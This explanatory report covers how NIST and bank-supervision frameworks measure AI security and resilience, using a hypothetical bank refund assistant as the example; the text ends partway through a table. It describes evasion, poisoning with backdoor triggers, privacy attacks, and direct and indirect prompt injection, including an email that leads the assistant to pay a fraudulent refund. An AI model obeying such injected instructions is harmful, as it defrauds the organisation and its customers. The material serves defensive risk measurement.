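# Measuring the security and resilience of AI systems under risk-management frameworks

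## Before 2023: security controls and model validation

Measuring the security and resilience of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means using a stated method to find out how well it withstands attack, what it reveals to unauthorised people, and how its operators can keep it running or restore it when something goes wrong. Resilience is the ability to keep working through an attack, fault or change, to degrade safely, and to recover. Companies and public bodies mostly do this work under a risk-management framework, a structured and usually voluntary set of outcomes or steps for finding, measuring and treating an organisation's risks. The most important frameworks for what follows come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and technical standards agency.

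Many of the ideas in NIST's first AI framework, published in January 2023, were older. They came from information security specialists, who protect computer systems and their data, and from model validators, who check the statistical models banks use to lend, trade and set aside capital. The two professions had little contact with each other.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434. Under the order, US agencies write "super intelligence" where they used to write "AI", for now with the same statutory meaning, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). This reference keeps "AI" and leaves official document titles unchanged.

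### An assistant that pays refunds

Suppose a bank puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a language model rented from a vendor. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of it. The assistant reads account records and customers' emails, answers questions, and can issue refunds of up to $200 without staff approval. Because it can issue refunds, it is an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text.

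A risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with the size of the harm. The bank caps each refund at $200, but a fraudster who finds a way to get a wrongful refund and repeats it 500 times overnight costs the bank $100,000, so the cap does little to limit the total loss. The cap is a control, a safeguard that an organisation puts in place and that someone else can check. A daily limit on total refunds would be another. Both serve the same control objective, a description of what a control must achieve, but not how. Here, the objective is that customers receive only the refunds the bank owes them. Two banks can share that objective and choose quite different controls.

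### Security controls and how assessors check them

*Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), a NIST publication, defines information security as the protection of information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, in order to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can see it, so one customer cannot read another's balance. Integrity means that nobody can alter information or a system without authority, so the balance the assistant reads is the true one. Availability means that the service works when people need it. These properties do not always deserve equal effort. For example, the guide sees no gain in measuring the confidentiality of a domain-name registry, the internet's public address book, because its entries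 need to be correct and reachable, not secret.

NIST's Risk Management Framework for information systems, set out in Special Publication (SP) 800-37, applies these aims in seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. It predates the similarly named AI framework of 2023, and the two are sometimes confused. For the refund assistant, the steps would be roughly as follows.

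1. **Prepare.** The bank decides who answers for the assistant and lists the data and systems that it touches.
2. **Categorise.** Staff rate as low, moderate or high the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability. Leaked account records might rate high and an hour's outage low. Under the federal rules the highest of these ratings governs the whole system.
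3. **Select.** Staff choose controls to match the rating, starting from a standard set and adjusting it.
4. **Implement.** Engineers put the controls in place and document how they work.
5. **Assess.** An assessor checks whether each control exists, operates as its designers intended and produces the desired result.
6. **Authorise.** A senior official looks at the risk that remains and either accepts it or refuses to let the system run.
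7. **Monitor.** Staff watch the system and its controls, and return to the earlier steps after a significant change.

The controls come from a catalogue, SP 800-53. Its fifth revision, published in 2020, has more than 1,000 controls and enhancements in 20 families, including access control, incident response, contingency planning and supply-chain risk management. NIST left blanks in many of them for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review a list of accounts. One of the most useful controls for the refund assistant is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. The assistant should be able to open the record of the customer whose case it is handling and no other. Since August 2025 NIST has also been adapting the catalogue to AI in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*.

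A companion volume, SP 800-53A, explains how to assess the controls. The assessor breaks a control into true-or-false statements, then gathers evidence by examining documents and settings, interviewing the people responsible, and testing the mechanism. The assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". For the cap on refunds, an assessor would read the payment software's configuration, ask an administrator which people can change it, and submit a refund of $201 to see whether the software rejects it. Ordinary software applies a fixed rule, so one rejection is good evidence that the software will reject the same refund later, unless someone changes the code or the settings.

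### From controls to measures

An assessor's finding covers one control on one occasion. NIST wrote SP 800-55 to help managers judge whether the whole security effort is working and what it is worth. *NIST revises guidelines for IT security metrics* (Route Fifty, 2008) reports that the July 2008 revision described three types of measure: how far an agency has put its security policy into practice, what its security services achieve, and how much security incidents disrupt its work. The 2024 edition, by Schroeder and colleagues, divides the second type into effectiveness and efficiency. The last column below applies the 2024 types to the refund assistant.

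| Type of measure | What managers learn | Example from Schroeder and colleagues | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Whether the control is in place | Percentage of systems with up-to-date patches | Percentage of the assistant's tools with an enforced spending limit |
| Effectiveness | Whether it works | Change over five years in the percentage of incidents that badly configured access controls caused | Percentage of wrongful refund requests that the controls stop |
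| Efficiency | How quickly it works | Mean time to respond to incidents, set against their cost | Minutes from the first wrongful refund to suspension of the refund tool |
| Impact | What it does for the organisation's mission | Percentage of the budget that goes to security controls | Dollars lost to wrongful refunds, with the cost of correcting them |

Implementation measures are the easiest to collect, because the organisation only has to count its own equipment. Effectiveness is much harder to measure. To know what share of wrongful requests the controls stop, the bank needs a count of all wrongful requests, including the ones nobody noticed. One way around this is to stage the attack, as in the phishing test that Schroeder and colleagues describe, where a company sends its own staff fake phishing emails and counts how many respond. They warn that a poorly designed test can produce a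 better score while revealing less about how staff would handle a convincing email. The score depends on the skill of whoever wrote the fake email, and this problem is worse when testers attack AI systems.

Schroeder and colleagues define measurement strictly, using the scales of the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A nominal scale sorts things into classes and an ordinal scale ranks them. An interval scale has equal steps, as a thermometer does, and a ratio scale also has a true zero, as money does. They count only results on interval and ratio scales as measures. The percentage of authorised accounts that belong to current employees is a measure, because 98% means the same thing everywhere. A consultant's rating of a company at "level 3" of security maturity is not, because the 3 is a label for a set of qualities. Averaging a 3 and a 5 to get a 4 gives a figure with no settled meaning, and the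 same is true of averaging the red, amber and green squares of a risk matrix. They allow such judgements, which they call qualitative or semi-quantitative assessments, and expect most organisations to combine them with measures.

They also distinguish a measure, which is the value itself, from a metric, which uses measures and other assessment results to track progress against a target. Writers on AI rarely keep to these distinctions, and this report uses both words for a quantity or graded judgement, obtained by a stated method, that describes a property of a system. The stricter distinction still matters when a framework produces a score.

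A usable measure also needs a record of how it is calculated and collected. The template in the 2024 guide has fields for the goal, scope, formula, target, evidence, date and frequency of collection, data source and people responsible. For the assistant, the formula might be the number of refunds with a matching complaint on file divided by all refunds issued that month, with a target of 99%. To avoid a conflict of interest, the person who collects the figures should, if possible, not own the information. Schroeder and colleagues suggest starting with few metrics, arguing that badly chosen ones erode confidence in the whole exercise.

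In this tradition, most measures of resilience were average times. Mean time to detect is how long a problem exists before someone finds it, and mean time to recovery is how long the system takes to come back after a failure. Mean time between failures indicates how often to expect the next one. These measures all assume that staff can recognise a failure when it happens. A crashed server is obvious, but an assistant that pays the wrong people while its answers still seem normal may not trigger any alarm, so the time to detect keeps growing.

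### Model validation in banks

On 4 April 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bank supervisors are public authorities that examine financial firms and can require them to correct faults. Bankers know the guidance as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter, or as OCC 2011-12. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it.

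The two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Model risk is the risk of loss from an incorrect or misused model. They said it arises mainly when a model contains errors that make its outputs inaccurate, or when a bank uses a sound model for a purpose it wasn't designed for. This misuse can be deliberate, as when a bank applies an old model to a new product, or accidental, as when customers change their behaviour but the model stays the same.

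The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. These people need the right incentives, which are stronger when they are separate from the developers. They also need the technical competence to understand the model and enough influence that the business cannot ignore their objections. The agencies preferred to judge independence by what validators did, such as whether a model had changed after criticism, rather than by reporting lines alone.

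One of the three core elements of validation was an evaluation of *conceptual soundness*, which reviewed the model's design, including its theory, choice of variables and assumptions, and whether the data resembled the cases the model would be used on. Validators also ran sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs a little to see whether the output changed a lot, and stress tests with extreme values.

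*Ongoing monitoring* starts once the model is in use. Staff check that the data feeds and code still work, compare the model's results with those of another model, and study overrides, the cases in which a person rejects the model's output. A high override rate often means that the model needs revision. For the refund assistant, the share of its refunds that staff later reverse would be a close equivalent of the override rate.

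*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's predictions with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which validators make this comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Banks back-test value-at-risk, a forecast of the loss that a trading portfolio should rarely exceed. At the 99% level, losses should exceed the forecast on about 2.5 of 250 trading days. Even a correct model would have five or more such days in roughly one year out of nine, assuming that the days are independent. A high count therefore calls for investigation but does not prove the model wrong. The agencies also wanted banks to check whether these days cluster.

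AI frameworks later grouped such checks as test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testing means running the system under set conditions and recording what happens, and evaluation means judging the results against criteria. Verification establishes that the system meets its specification, and validation that it suits its intended use. The refund assistant could pass verification by never paying more than $200 but fail validation by paying the wrong customers.

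The agencies applied all this to purchased models as well as a bank's own, which can be awkward with a rented language model. The bank can check a sample of the assistant's refunds and monitor overrides, but it can do much less to assess conceptual soundness when the vendor doesn't share the training data and design. Where a bank could not carry out the necessary validation, the Federal Reserve and OCC expected it to document the gap, inform the model's users and senior management, and add compensating controls, such as a $200 cap. They also expected banks to review each model at least once a year and validate it again after material changes, but a bank may not know when a vendor has changed a rented model.

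It is unclear whether the assistant would have counted as a "model" in 2011, because a written reply to a customer, unlike a fraud score, is not a quantitative estimate. The agencies left more qualitative approaches outside the scope of the guidance but added in a footnote that these should still undergo a rigorous control process.

The legal status of such a text matters as much as its scope. Laws and regulations are binding. For example, the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), notes that the capital rules for the largest banks contained explicit validation requirements. A bank that ignored these requirements was in breach. Supervisory guidance describes what a supervisor regards as sound practice. It does not have the force of law, as the US banking agencies stated in their own rules in 2021, but examiners use it to decide what to ask and can act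 on unsafe practices they find. Examiners do not check the use of a voluntary framework unless a law, a contract or a supervisor requires it. The same text can be binding for some organizations and optional for others, as with SP 800-53, which federal agencies must draw their controls from and private banks may choose to use.

### Attacks on a learned model

Neither profession had a settled method for a system that an attacker can mislead through its ordinary inputs. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, and an attacker can exploit what it has learned without breaking into anything. In March 2025 NIST finalised a taxonomy of these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025), which classifies them by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. The goals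 of disrupting the service, corrupting its outputs and extracting private information correspond closely to the old security properties. For systems that generate text or images, NIST adds the goal of getting the system to produce material that its operator has forbidden.

**Evasion** takes place when the model is in use. The attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, often with a change a person would consider trivial. A thief might vary the size and timing of card payments until the bank's fraud model scores them as normal.

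**Poisoning** happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data or the model's internal parameters. This may make the model worse at everything, or give it a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. If the bank trained its assistant further on past correspondence, a fraudster could send many complaints containing the same odd phrase, hoping the model would learn to associate that phrase with a refund.

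**Privacy attacks** use a model's answers to learn information its owner did not mean to disclose. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training data, which is itself sensitive if, for example, the data came from customers in default. In data reconstruction, the attacker recovers the content of the records. In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the model by sending it many queries.

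In **prompt injection**, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, to make the model follow them. In the *direct* form, the attacker is the user, who might type into the chat that the refund policy has changed and that he qualifies for a refund. In the *indirect* form, the attacker hides the instructions in material that the model will read on someone else's behalf. For example, he might email a bank in a real customer's name and include an instruction to send a $195 refund to a new card. Nothing happens until the customer asks the bank's assistant about her account and it reads the email along with the rest of her file.

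**Supply-chain attacks** reach the organisation through something it obtains from others, such as a model, a data set or a software package. Many are poisoning attacks that took place upstream, before the bank was involved. The suppliers and their components together make up the system's value chain.

The existing controls would not stop the indirect injection. The email arrives through the proper channel and contains no malicious code for a scanner to find. SP 800-53 has a control for checking that inputs are valid, but it works best on inputs with a fixed form, such as a date or an account number, and a request for money in ordinary English has no fixed form to check. The assistant has permission to read the file and to pay, and the amount is under the cap. An assessor could mark each of these controls "satisfied", and the bank would still lose the money.

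Model validators would probably have missed it too. Back-testing estimates a model's average error over the inputs that customers and markets supply, whereas an attacker searches all the inputs he can send for one that produces a large error. A model can have a tiny average error and a very large maximum error. If the assistant mishandles one ordinary email in 10,000, a validator will be pleased with it, but a fraudster who discovers which kind of email it mishandles can send only that kind. Sensitivity analysis comes closest to a test for evasion, because validators look for small changes in the input that have large effects. But they choose the changes themselves, usually in a handful of known variables, and they aren't trying to exploit the model.

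NIST makes a similar distinction on its *AI Research* page about security and resilience, revised in August 2026. Many of the risks are the same as for any software, and established controls apply to them. However, existing frameworks and guidance cannot comprehensively address evasion, model extraction, membership inference, attacks on availability and other attacks on machine learning. The older practices still limit the damage. If the payment software enforces the $200 cap, an injected instruction cannot raise it, whereas an attacker may be able to override a cap that appears only in the assistant's instructions. Least privilege keeps other customers' records out of reach, and a daily ceiling limits repeated refunds.

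The older practices had no way to measure how often attacks on the model itself would succeed. A security team can fix a flaw in ordinary code and repeat the test. The owner of a language model can train it further or filter its input, but the same attack in different words may still succeed. One refused refund of $201 is good evidence about the payment software, but an assessor has to send the assistant many malicious emails, in many wordings, before the results begin to describe its behavior beyond the emails tested.

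## January 2023: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. The drafting took 18 months and drew extensive comment from government, industry and civil society, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). NIST published a first draft in March 2022, a second that August, and the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), on 26 January 2023.

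The framework is voluntary. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size, in any industry, that design, build, buy or run AI systems, so the same text applies to a film recommender, a medical scanner and the bank's refund assistant. NIST planned a formal review by 2028, but the web edition, NIST's *Executive Summary*, now carries a notice that a revision is under way, following the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The numbers and wording below come from version 1.0.

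### Four functions

The AI RMF has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a sentence or two describing an outcome, such as a documented risk tolerance or a working procedure for switching a system off.

| Function | What an organisation does | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff and keeps an inventory of its AI systems | Names the executive who answers for the assistant's refunds |
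| Map | Establishes the system's purpose, users, components and possible harms | Records that the assistant reads emails from strangers and can pay out money |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system for the risks listed under Map | Sends the assistant malicious emails and counts the wrongful refunds |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, treats them, plans for incidents and decides whether the system should run | Adds staff approval, lowers the cap or withdraws the refund tool |

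Govern applies across the other three functions. Once Govern is in place, NIST expects most organisations to start with Map and continue to Measure or Manage, returning to earlier functions whenever they learn something new. They can also take the functions in another order, or use only some of the subcategories. This process is much looser than the seven steps of NIST's older framework for information systems, and the AI RMF came with no catalogue of controls.

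NIST names seven characteristics that make an AI system trustworthy. Validity and reliability together count as the first, and they are the base for the other six: safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. Improving one characteristic can weaken another. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are scarce. Measurement can show how large such a trade-off is, but NIST notes that it cannot determine which side to favour.

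### How Measure works

The Measure function contains 22 of the framework's 72 subcategories, grouped into four categories. NIST accepts quantitative, qualitative and mixed methods, so an expert's rating of "high" or "low" is allowed, although Schroeder and colleagues would not call it a measure.

The organisation first chooses methods and metrics for the risks it listed under Map, starting with the most significant (MEASURE 1). If it will not or cannot measure a risk, it records that. This is useful because, in a summary for senior managers, an untested risk can easily look like one that passed its test. NIST also publishes the Playbook, an online companion with suggested actions for each subcategory. Its chapter on this function, *Measure*, suggests recording the metrics that staff considered and rejected, and justifying any decision to leave a risk unmeasured.

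Under MEASURE 1, regular assessments should also involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. This is close to the bank supervisors' "effective challenge", and NIST cites SR 11-7 among its references for the subcategory. There, NIST also recommends looking beyond classical measures, which average across test cases, to the pockets of serious failure that an attacker looks for.

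The second step is to evaluate the system itself (MEASURE 2). In the first four of its 13 subcategories, staff document their test sets and tools, protect any human subjects, test under conditions similar to real use, and keep monitoring the system after launch. The next eight cover validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, transparency and accountability, explanation, privacy, fairness, and environmental impact. In the last, the organisation checks whether its metrics and testing processes are effective.

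MEASURE 3 covers tracking risks over time, since users, attackers and the system itself all change after launch. For risks that have no usable metric yet, NIST suggests methods such as bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report faults) and records of how often each problem occurs and how severe it is. Customers should also be able to report problems and appeal against results, and the organisation should build their reports into its metrics. With the refund assistant, the first person to notice an attack may well be a customer whose statement shows a refund going to a card she doesn't own.

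The remaining category, MEASURE 4, covers whether the measurements work. If the bank's testers report that the assistant resists almost every attack while the fraud desk sees wrongful refunds rising, the tests have probably missed something. The bank then uses such field data to correct its tests, and consults fraud investigators, customers and others who see the system in use. NIST suggests establishing baseline values to compare later measurements against, and counting how often people override the system.

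### The wording on security and privacy

Under MEASURE 2.7, an organisation evaluates and documents "AI system security and resilience", as identified in the Map function. NIST ties security to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Resilience also covers disruptions that are not attacks. For example, it includes whether the assistant still handles refunds properly after the vendor replaces the rented model overnight. The assistant might degrade safely by continuing to answer questions but passing every refund request to staff. NIST treats resilience as part of security, which also includes protocols to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from attacks.

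The wording of MEASURE 2.7 is weaker than that of the subcategories just before it. Under 2.5, the organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and under 2.6 that it is safe and that the risk remaining after treatment does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to bear to achieve its objectives. Under 2.7, it only has to evaluate and document security. A bank whose assistant failed against half of all attacks could satisfy the wording of 2.7 by documenting the results, since acting on them falls under the Manage function.

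Under MEASURE 2.10, the organisation likewise examines and documents the "privacy risk of the AI system" identified under Map. Privacy here is wider than confidentiality. NIST describes it as the norms and practices that help to safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity, and warns that AI systems can infer private facts about people. If the refund assistant guessed from a customer's card payments that she was ill and mentioned it in a reply, it would invade her privacy without opening any record it wasn't allowed to open.

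The Playbook is more mathematical on privacy than on security. NIST suggests metrics such as k-anonymity, which requires that each person in a data set look the same as at least k − 1 others on the details that could identify them. It also suggests differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. NIST gives no value of k, and tells organisations to work out the best differential privacy metrics with privacy experts, users and others who know the setting.

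### From Map to Manage

The words "as identified in the Map function" strongly affect what the testers find. Suppose the bank's staff record under Map that the assistant reads incoming emails, that anyone can send one, and that a refund can reach $200. They also set the bank's risk tolerance at $10,000 of wrongful refunds a day. The testers then send 400 emails with hidden instructions, and 12 (3%) produce a refund.

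Under Manage, someone now has to decide whether 3% is acceptable. Fifty refunds of $200 reach the limit, so at this rate a fraudster would need the assistant to read about 1,700 of his emails in a day. The bank might reasonably accept the risk if it receives 500 emails a day, but probably shouldn't if it receives 50,000. NIST lists four possible responses. Here, the bank could mitigate the risk with a daily ceiling on refunds, transfer it with an insurance policy, avoid it by removing the refund tool, or accept it with a signed decision to bear the losses. The bank then documents the remaining risk and makes sure that someone has the means and the responsibility to switch the assistant off.

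If the staff had written under Map only that customers type questions into a chat window, the testers would have attacked only the chat window. The assistant might have refused every request, and the bank could have recorded an excellent result for Measure 2.7 while the email route was still open.

### What the bank must decide for itself

For 2.7, NIST suggests that organisations establish and track security tests and metrics, and gives five examples: red-teaming activities, the frequency and rate of anomalous events, system down-time, incident response times, and time-to-bypass. Red-teaming is the activity of testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, and testers can draw many different metrics from it. Time-to-bypass is how long someone needs to get around a safeguard, which depends heavily on who is trying. Down-time and response times come from the older security tradition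 and share its weakness, which is that staff must first recognise a failure. The examples do not include the most obvious figure for a red team to report, the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, such as the 3% above.

NIST also suggests that red teams check whether the system can return to normal after an adverse event and whether it performs as its makers claim. Suggested countermeasures include authentication and throttling, which limits how fast anyone can send requests. NIST recommends sharing attack patterns with incident databases and with organisations that run similar systems, and treating a supplier's failure to provide security information as a warning sign.

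In none of this does NIST prescribe a metric, a threshold or a pass mark. In its suggestions for MEASURE 1.1, it tells organisations to define acceptable limits themselves. A conscientious bank would therefore have to settle at least the following before it could evaluate the refund assistant:

- **The attacker.** Testers could imitate a stranger with an email account, a customer with a login, or an employee who has read the assistant's instructions.
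- **Success.** The bank must decide whether an attack counts if the assistant tries to pay but the payment software blocks it, or if it reveals a balance without paying anything.
- **The size and quality of the test.** This covers how many emails the testers send, in how many wordings and languages, and how long they may spend rewriting an email after a refusal.
- **The system under test.** Results apply to one model with one set of instructions and tools. The bank needs to know which changes call for a new test, including changes that the vendor makes without warning.
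- **The pass mark.** A rate that is tolerable for small wrongful refunds may be far too high for leaked account records.
- **Time limits.** Staff need targets for noticing wrongful refunds, suspending the refund tool and restoring the service.
- **Authority.** Someone must be able to stop the launch after a bad result, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on it.

Two banks could answer all of these carefully and end up with figures that nobody can compare.

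### Why NIST set no thresholds

NIST had three main reasons for leaving so much open. First, the framework is voluntary and covers every sector and use. When work began, NIST decided that it should be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", with no one-size-fits-all requirements. A limit that suited refunds would make no sense for a medical scanner, and a company with ten employees could not run a large bank's tests.

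Second, organisations differ in how much risk they can tolerate. NIST describes tolerance as highly dependent on context and likely to change as policies and norms evolve. It says organisations should follow any criteria already set by a law, regulator or profession, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance of their own. NIST acknowledges that a risk-management framework may not be readily applicable where people cannot yet specify a tolerance.

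The third reason was that, in 2023, NIST saw no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk and trustworthiness. Laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. A model's developer may use different metrics from the company that deploys it, or may not disclose its metrics. Metrics can also be oversimplified or gamed. NIST therefore left the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement. It added that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

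Critics say that a framework this open commits its users to very little. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing the risks of advanced AI, companies are free to ignore the AI RMF, and NIST does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. NIST did write that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" if, for example, severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but each organisation using the framework judges for itself whether those conditions are met.

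Others object to the lack of method. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) describes a "methodology void" in the AI RMF, the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. It argues that organisations have to assess risk but nobody prescribes how, although the AI RMF is voluntary and so does not require an assessment. Investors and consumers may also struggle to judge from such an open framework how well an organisation manages its risks, according to *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024), which proposes a maturity model, a scale for grading how developed an organisation's practices are. A grade would help them somewhat, but it would describe the organisation's procedures, so a bank could earn a high grade for its testing programme even if its AI assistant did badly in the tests.

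The AI RMF encourages the use of metrics without proposing a specific set, and security standards generally do the same, according to an earlier review of the literature and standards cited in *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021). The paper also cites other researchers' finding that hardly any security metric has a solid theoretical or empirical basis. If that is right, a universal pass mark in 2023 would have been close to arbitrary, and companies would have worked to meet it anyway.

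I think this defence justifies leaving out thresholds but not leaving out method. NIST could have asked anyone reporting a security test to state the number of attempts, the attacker's access and skill, the definition of success and the version tested. Organisations could still have chosen their own tolerance, and outsiders could have compared the results. NIST listed both offering metrics for AI risk and not being prescriptive among its aims for the framework, but version 1.0 mostly followed the second aim. The gap remained in 2026, when *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda for the field, listed what counts as adequate protection among the questions still unresolved in standards.

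### An audit of the framework

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the framework's gaps by auditing it alongside two European documents, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from Britain's data-protection regulator and the EU's ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. According to the paper's first version, five researchers went through the documents line by line, and four industry experts validated the audit.

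The team then built four scores. The Risk Severity Index measures how serious the concerns are, the Attack Vector Potential Index measures how much opportunity they give an attacker, the Compliance-Security Gap Percentage measures the share of risks that remain even if an organisation complies, and the Root Cause Vulnerability Score measures the underlying causes. Cyber Science Lab's summary of the results, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, reports 136 concerns across the three documents. NIST's framework does not address 69.23% of the identified risks. ALTAI has the worst score for attack vectors, at 0.51, and the British toolkit has the largest compliance gap.

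Reporting the result as 69.23% implies more precision than the method can give. If the figure is a simple share of a count, the total must be a multiple of 13, because with no more than 136 concerns only fractions equal to 9/13 round to 69.23%. The count could be 9 of 13, 18 of 26 or 27 of 39, for example. One changed verdict would move the result by almost eight percentage points with 13 concerns, and by about two and a half with 39.

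The larger problem is that the score depends on judgement at each stage. Researchers decide what counts as a concern, whether a passage addresses it and how severe it is. A formula can combine these decisions consistently, but cannot make them less subjective. Validation by four experts is a useful check, but agreeing with a list is easier than arriving at the same one independently. A better test would be to have a second team audit the same documents without seeing the first team's list, then compare the two lists.

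The percentage also depends on what the auditors expect a framework to contain. NIST deliberately left out specific safeguards, so an auditor who looks for them will find many missing. A bank that uses the AI RMF and adds its own strong controls could be very secure, while one that follows every subcategory on paper could still be easy to attack. Madhavan and colleagues studied the texts of frameworks, so their 69.23% doesn't measure how often attacks succeed against organisations that use them. I would use the audit as a list of points for a bank to check against its own controls, not to rank the three documents.

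### Who uses it

Solid evidence about adoption is scarce. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page links to examples of organisations that use the framework but does not count them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) calls it "widely adopted" and notes that several US agencies refer to it. It also notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised the framework, along with ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for an affirmative defence, a legal argument that can protect a company from liability even if the facts alleged against it are true. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that promoted the framework, but this did not withdraw the framework itself.

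These citations by governments and legislators don't show how many companies measure anything because of the AI RMF. Even a survey would be hard to interpret, because an organisation that applies all 72 subcategories and one that applies a handful could both fairly say they use the framework. NIST also left to future work the question of whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, and encouraged users to evaluate whether it had improved their ability to manage risk.

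In February 2026, the Cyber Risk Institute rewrote the NIST AI Risk Management Framework in more specific terms for financial firms. Rewrites like this are the clearest sign that an industry took the framework seriously.

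## July 2024: the Generative AI Profile and information integrity

NIST had already made its framework more specific in July 2024, when it published the Generative AI Profile. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after NIST had circulated both drafts of the AI RMF and eight weeks before it published the final version. Within months, companies were putting language models in front of their customers, and the framework had little advice specific to such models. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden directed NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or video.

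NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is usually called by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, or its number, AI 600-1, because its title is almost the same as the framework's. A profile applies the AI RMF's functions and subcategories to one setting or technology. This one covers every industry and, like the framework, is voluntary.

The older advice is harder to apply to generative models. Their training data may be too large for people to vet. Because large models are hard to train, many companies build on the same few, and a fault in one can spread to all the products that use it. Customers can also type anything, which widens the gap between laboratory tests and real use. NIST called the science of AI measurement and safety "generally immature" and covered only risks with existing evidence, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

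The working group that advised NIST concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before launch and incident disclosure. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed. The group's interest in provenance shaped the whole profile, including the parts about security.

### The twelve risks

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
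| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or inference of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too uniform |
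| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much, too little, or becoming emotionally attached to it |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, and large-scale deception |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent |
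| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or poorly vetted models, data and software from suppliers |

Some of these risks, such as help with making a nuclear weapon, hardly concern a bank with a refund assistant. But a bank that had thought only about fraud might have missed others, such as confabulation, or staff approving whatever the assistant proposes because it is usually right.

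### How the numbered actions work

Most of the profile consists of suggested actions, each with an identifier. The letters give the function (GV for Govern, MP for Map, MS for Measure, MG for Manage), the middle number gives the AI RMF subcategory, and the last three digits number the actions within it. For example, GV-1.3-002 is the second action under GOVERN 1.3, in which NIST suggests organisations set minimum thresholds for performance and review them before approving a launch. This goes further than version 1.0, although the organisation still chooses the thresholds.

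NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses, so a bank worried about confabulation can find the relevant actions. It also lists the tasks involved in each subcategory, because an action for a model's developer may not apply to a company that rents the model. The profile covers only part of the framework. Under Measure, it has actions for 16 of the 22 subcategories, and NIST left room to add others later.

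The identifiers also let other organisations connect the profile to their own controls. The Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* matches them to version 2026.1 of a separate control catalogue. It pairs GV-1.1-001, on complying with the law, with control CPL-01 and labels the relationship "intersects with", meaning that the two overlap but are not equivalent. A company with CPL-01 in place therefore still has to check which parts of NIST's action that control doesn't cover.

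### The actions for security and resilience

MEASURE 2.7, the subcategory on security and resilience, has nine actions. The last column applies them to the refund assistant.

| Identifier | Suggested action, shortened | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.7-001 | Apply established security measures to assess threats such as backdoors, data breaches, compromised software and model theft | List every way in, from the vendor's software to the email inbox |
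| MS-2.7-002 | Benchmark security and resilience related to content provenance against industry standards | Compare the bank's checks on customers' photographs with the best available |
| MS-2.7-003 | Survey users about their satisfaction with AI-generated content and whether they think content is authentic | Ask customers whether they recognise the label on the assistant's replies |
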